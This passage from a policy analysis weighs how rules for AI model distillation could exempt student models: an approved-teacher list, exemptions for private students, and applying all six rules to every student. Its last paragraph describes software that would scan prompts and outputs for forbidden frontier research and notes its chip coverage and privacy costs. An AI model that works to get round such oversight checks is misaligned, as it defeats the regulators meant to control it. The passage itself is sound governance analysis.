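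DistilBERT and the R1 student would qualify if BERT and R1 were on the list, but the dangerous student would not. People who make small models would not have to pay for their own tests. A flat fee is hardest on the cheapest projects. Alpaca, for example, cost less than $600, so a $6,000 evaluation would have cost more than ten times as much as the model.

The list would still have drawbacks. Users would have to wait for the regulator to test each new teacher, and a slow regulator could leave them with outdated models. Nobody could publish a large student trained from random parameters without separate permission, so makers of open models would depend on ageing base models. The regulator might also discover a teacher's dangerous skill only after people had published its students. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to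 30 days without further approval. With a similar power, the regulator could stop new distillation from that teacher but could not recall the students already in circulation.

An exemption for private students could combine the test, safeguards and duties rules, with no special limit on computation. The flagship's developer would have to show that the student was no better than the original flagship, protect both equally and accept the same duties for both. The private student in the table would qualify, even if its flagship were past the danger threshold. A more capable successor would fail the tests, as long as they could detect the improvement.

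If an exemption covered only distilled models that their developers keep private, customers would get the lower price but not the model itself. That may suit someone who wants help with a letter, but not a factory that needs to run a small model on its own machines. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation partly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. A country with this exemption would give up much of that benefit.

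Applying all six rules to every student model would be safer in theory, but it would forbid DistilBERT, because the safeguards rule excludes every published model. It would also favor large companies with their own lawyers and evaluators over university laboratories. Scher warns that badly designed checks on research could lead to excessive surveillance and suppress legitimate work. Requiring inspection of every small fine-tuning run would carry that risk.

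No combination of the six rules addresses the objection that cheaper copies could speed up frontier research. A student can be small, weaker than its teacher, well guarded and harmless to the public, and still run thousands of experiments for its developer. Preventing that would require limits on what the student does after training. Scher describes software that would scan prompts and outputs for forbidden research, but it would need to cover nearly all the relevant chips to be reliable. Ordinary users would lose some privacy, because the software would have to read their requests to find the few that involve forbidden research.
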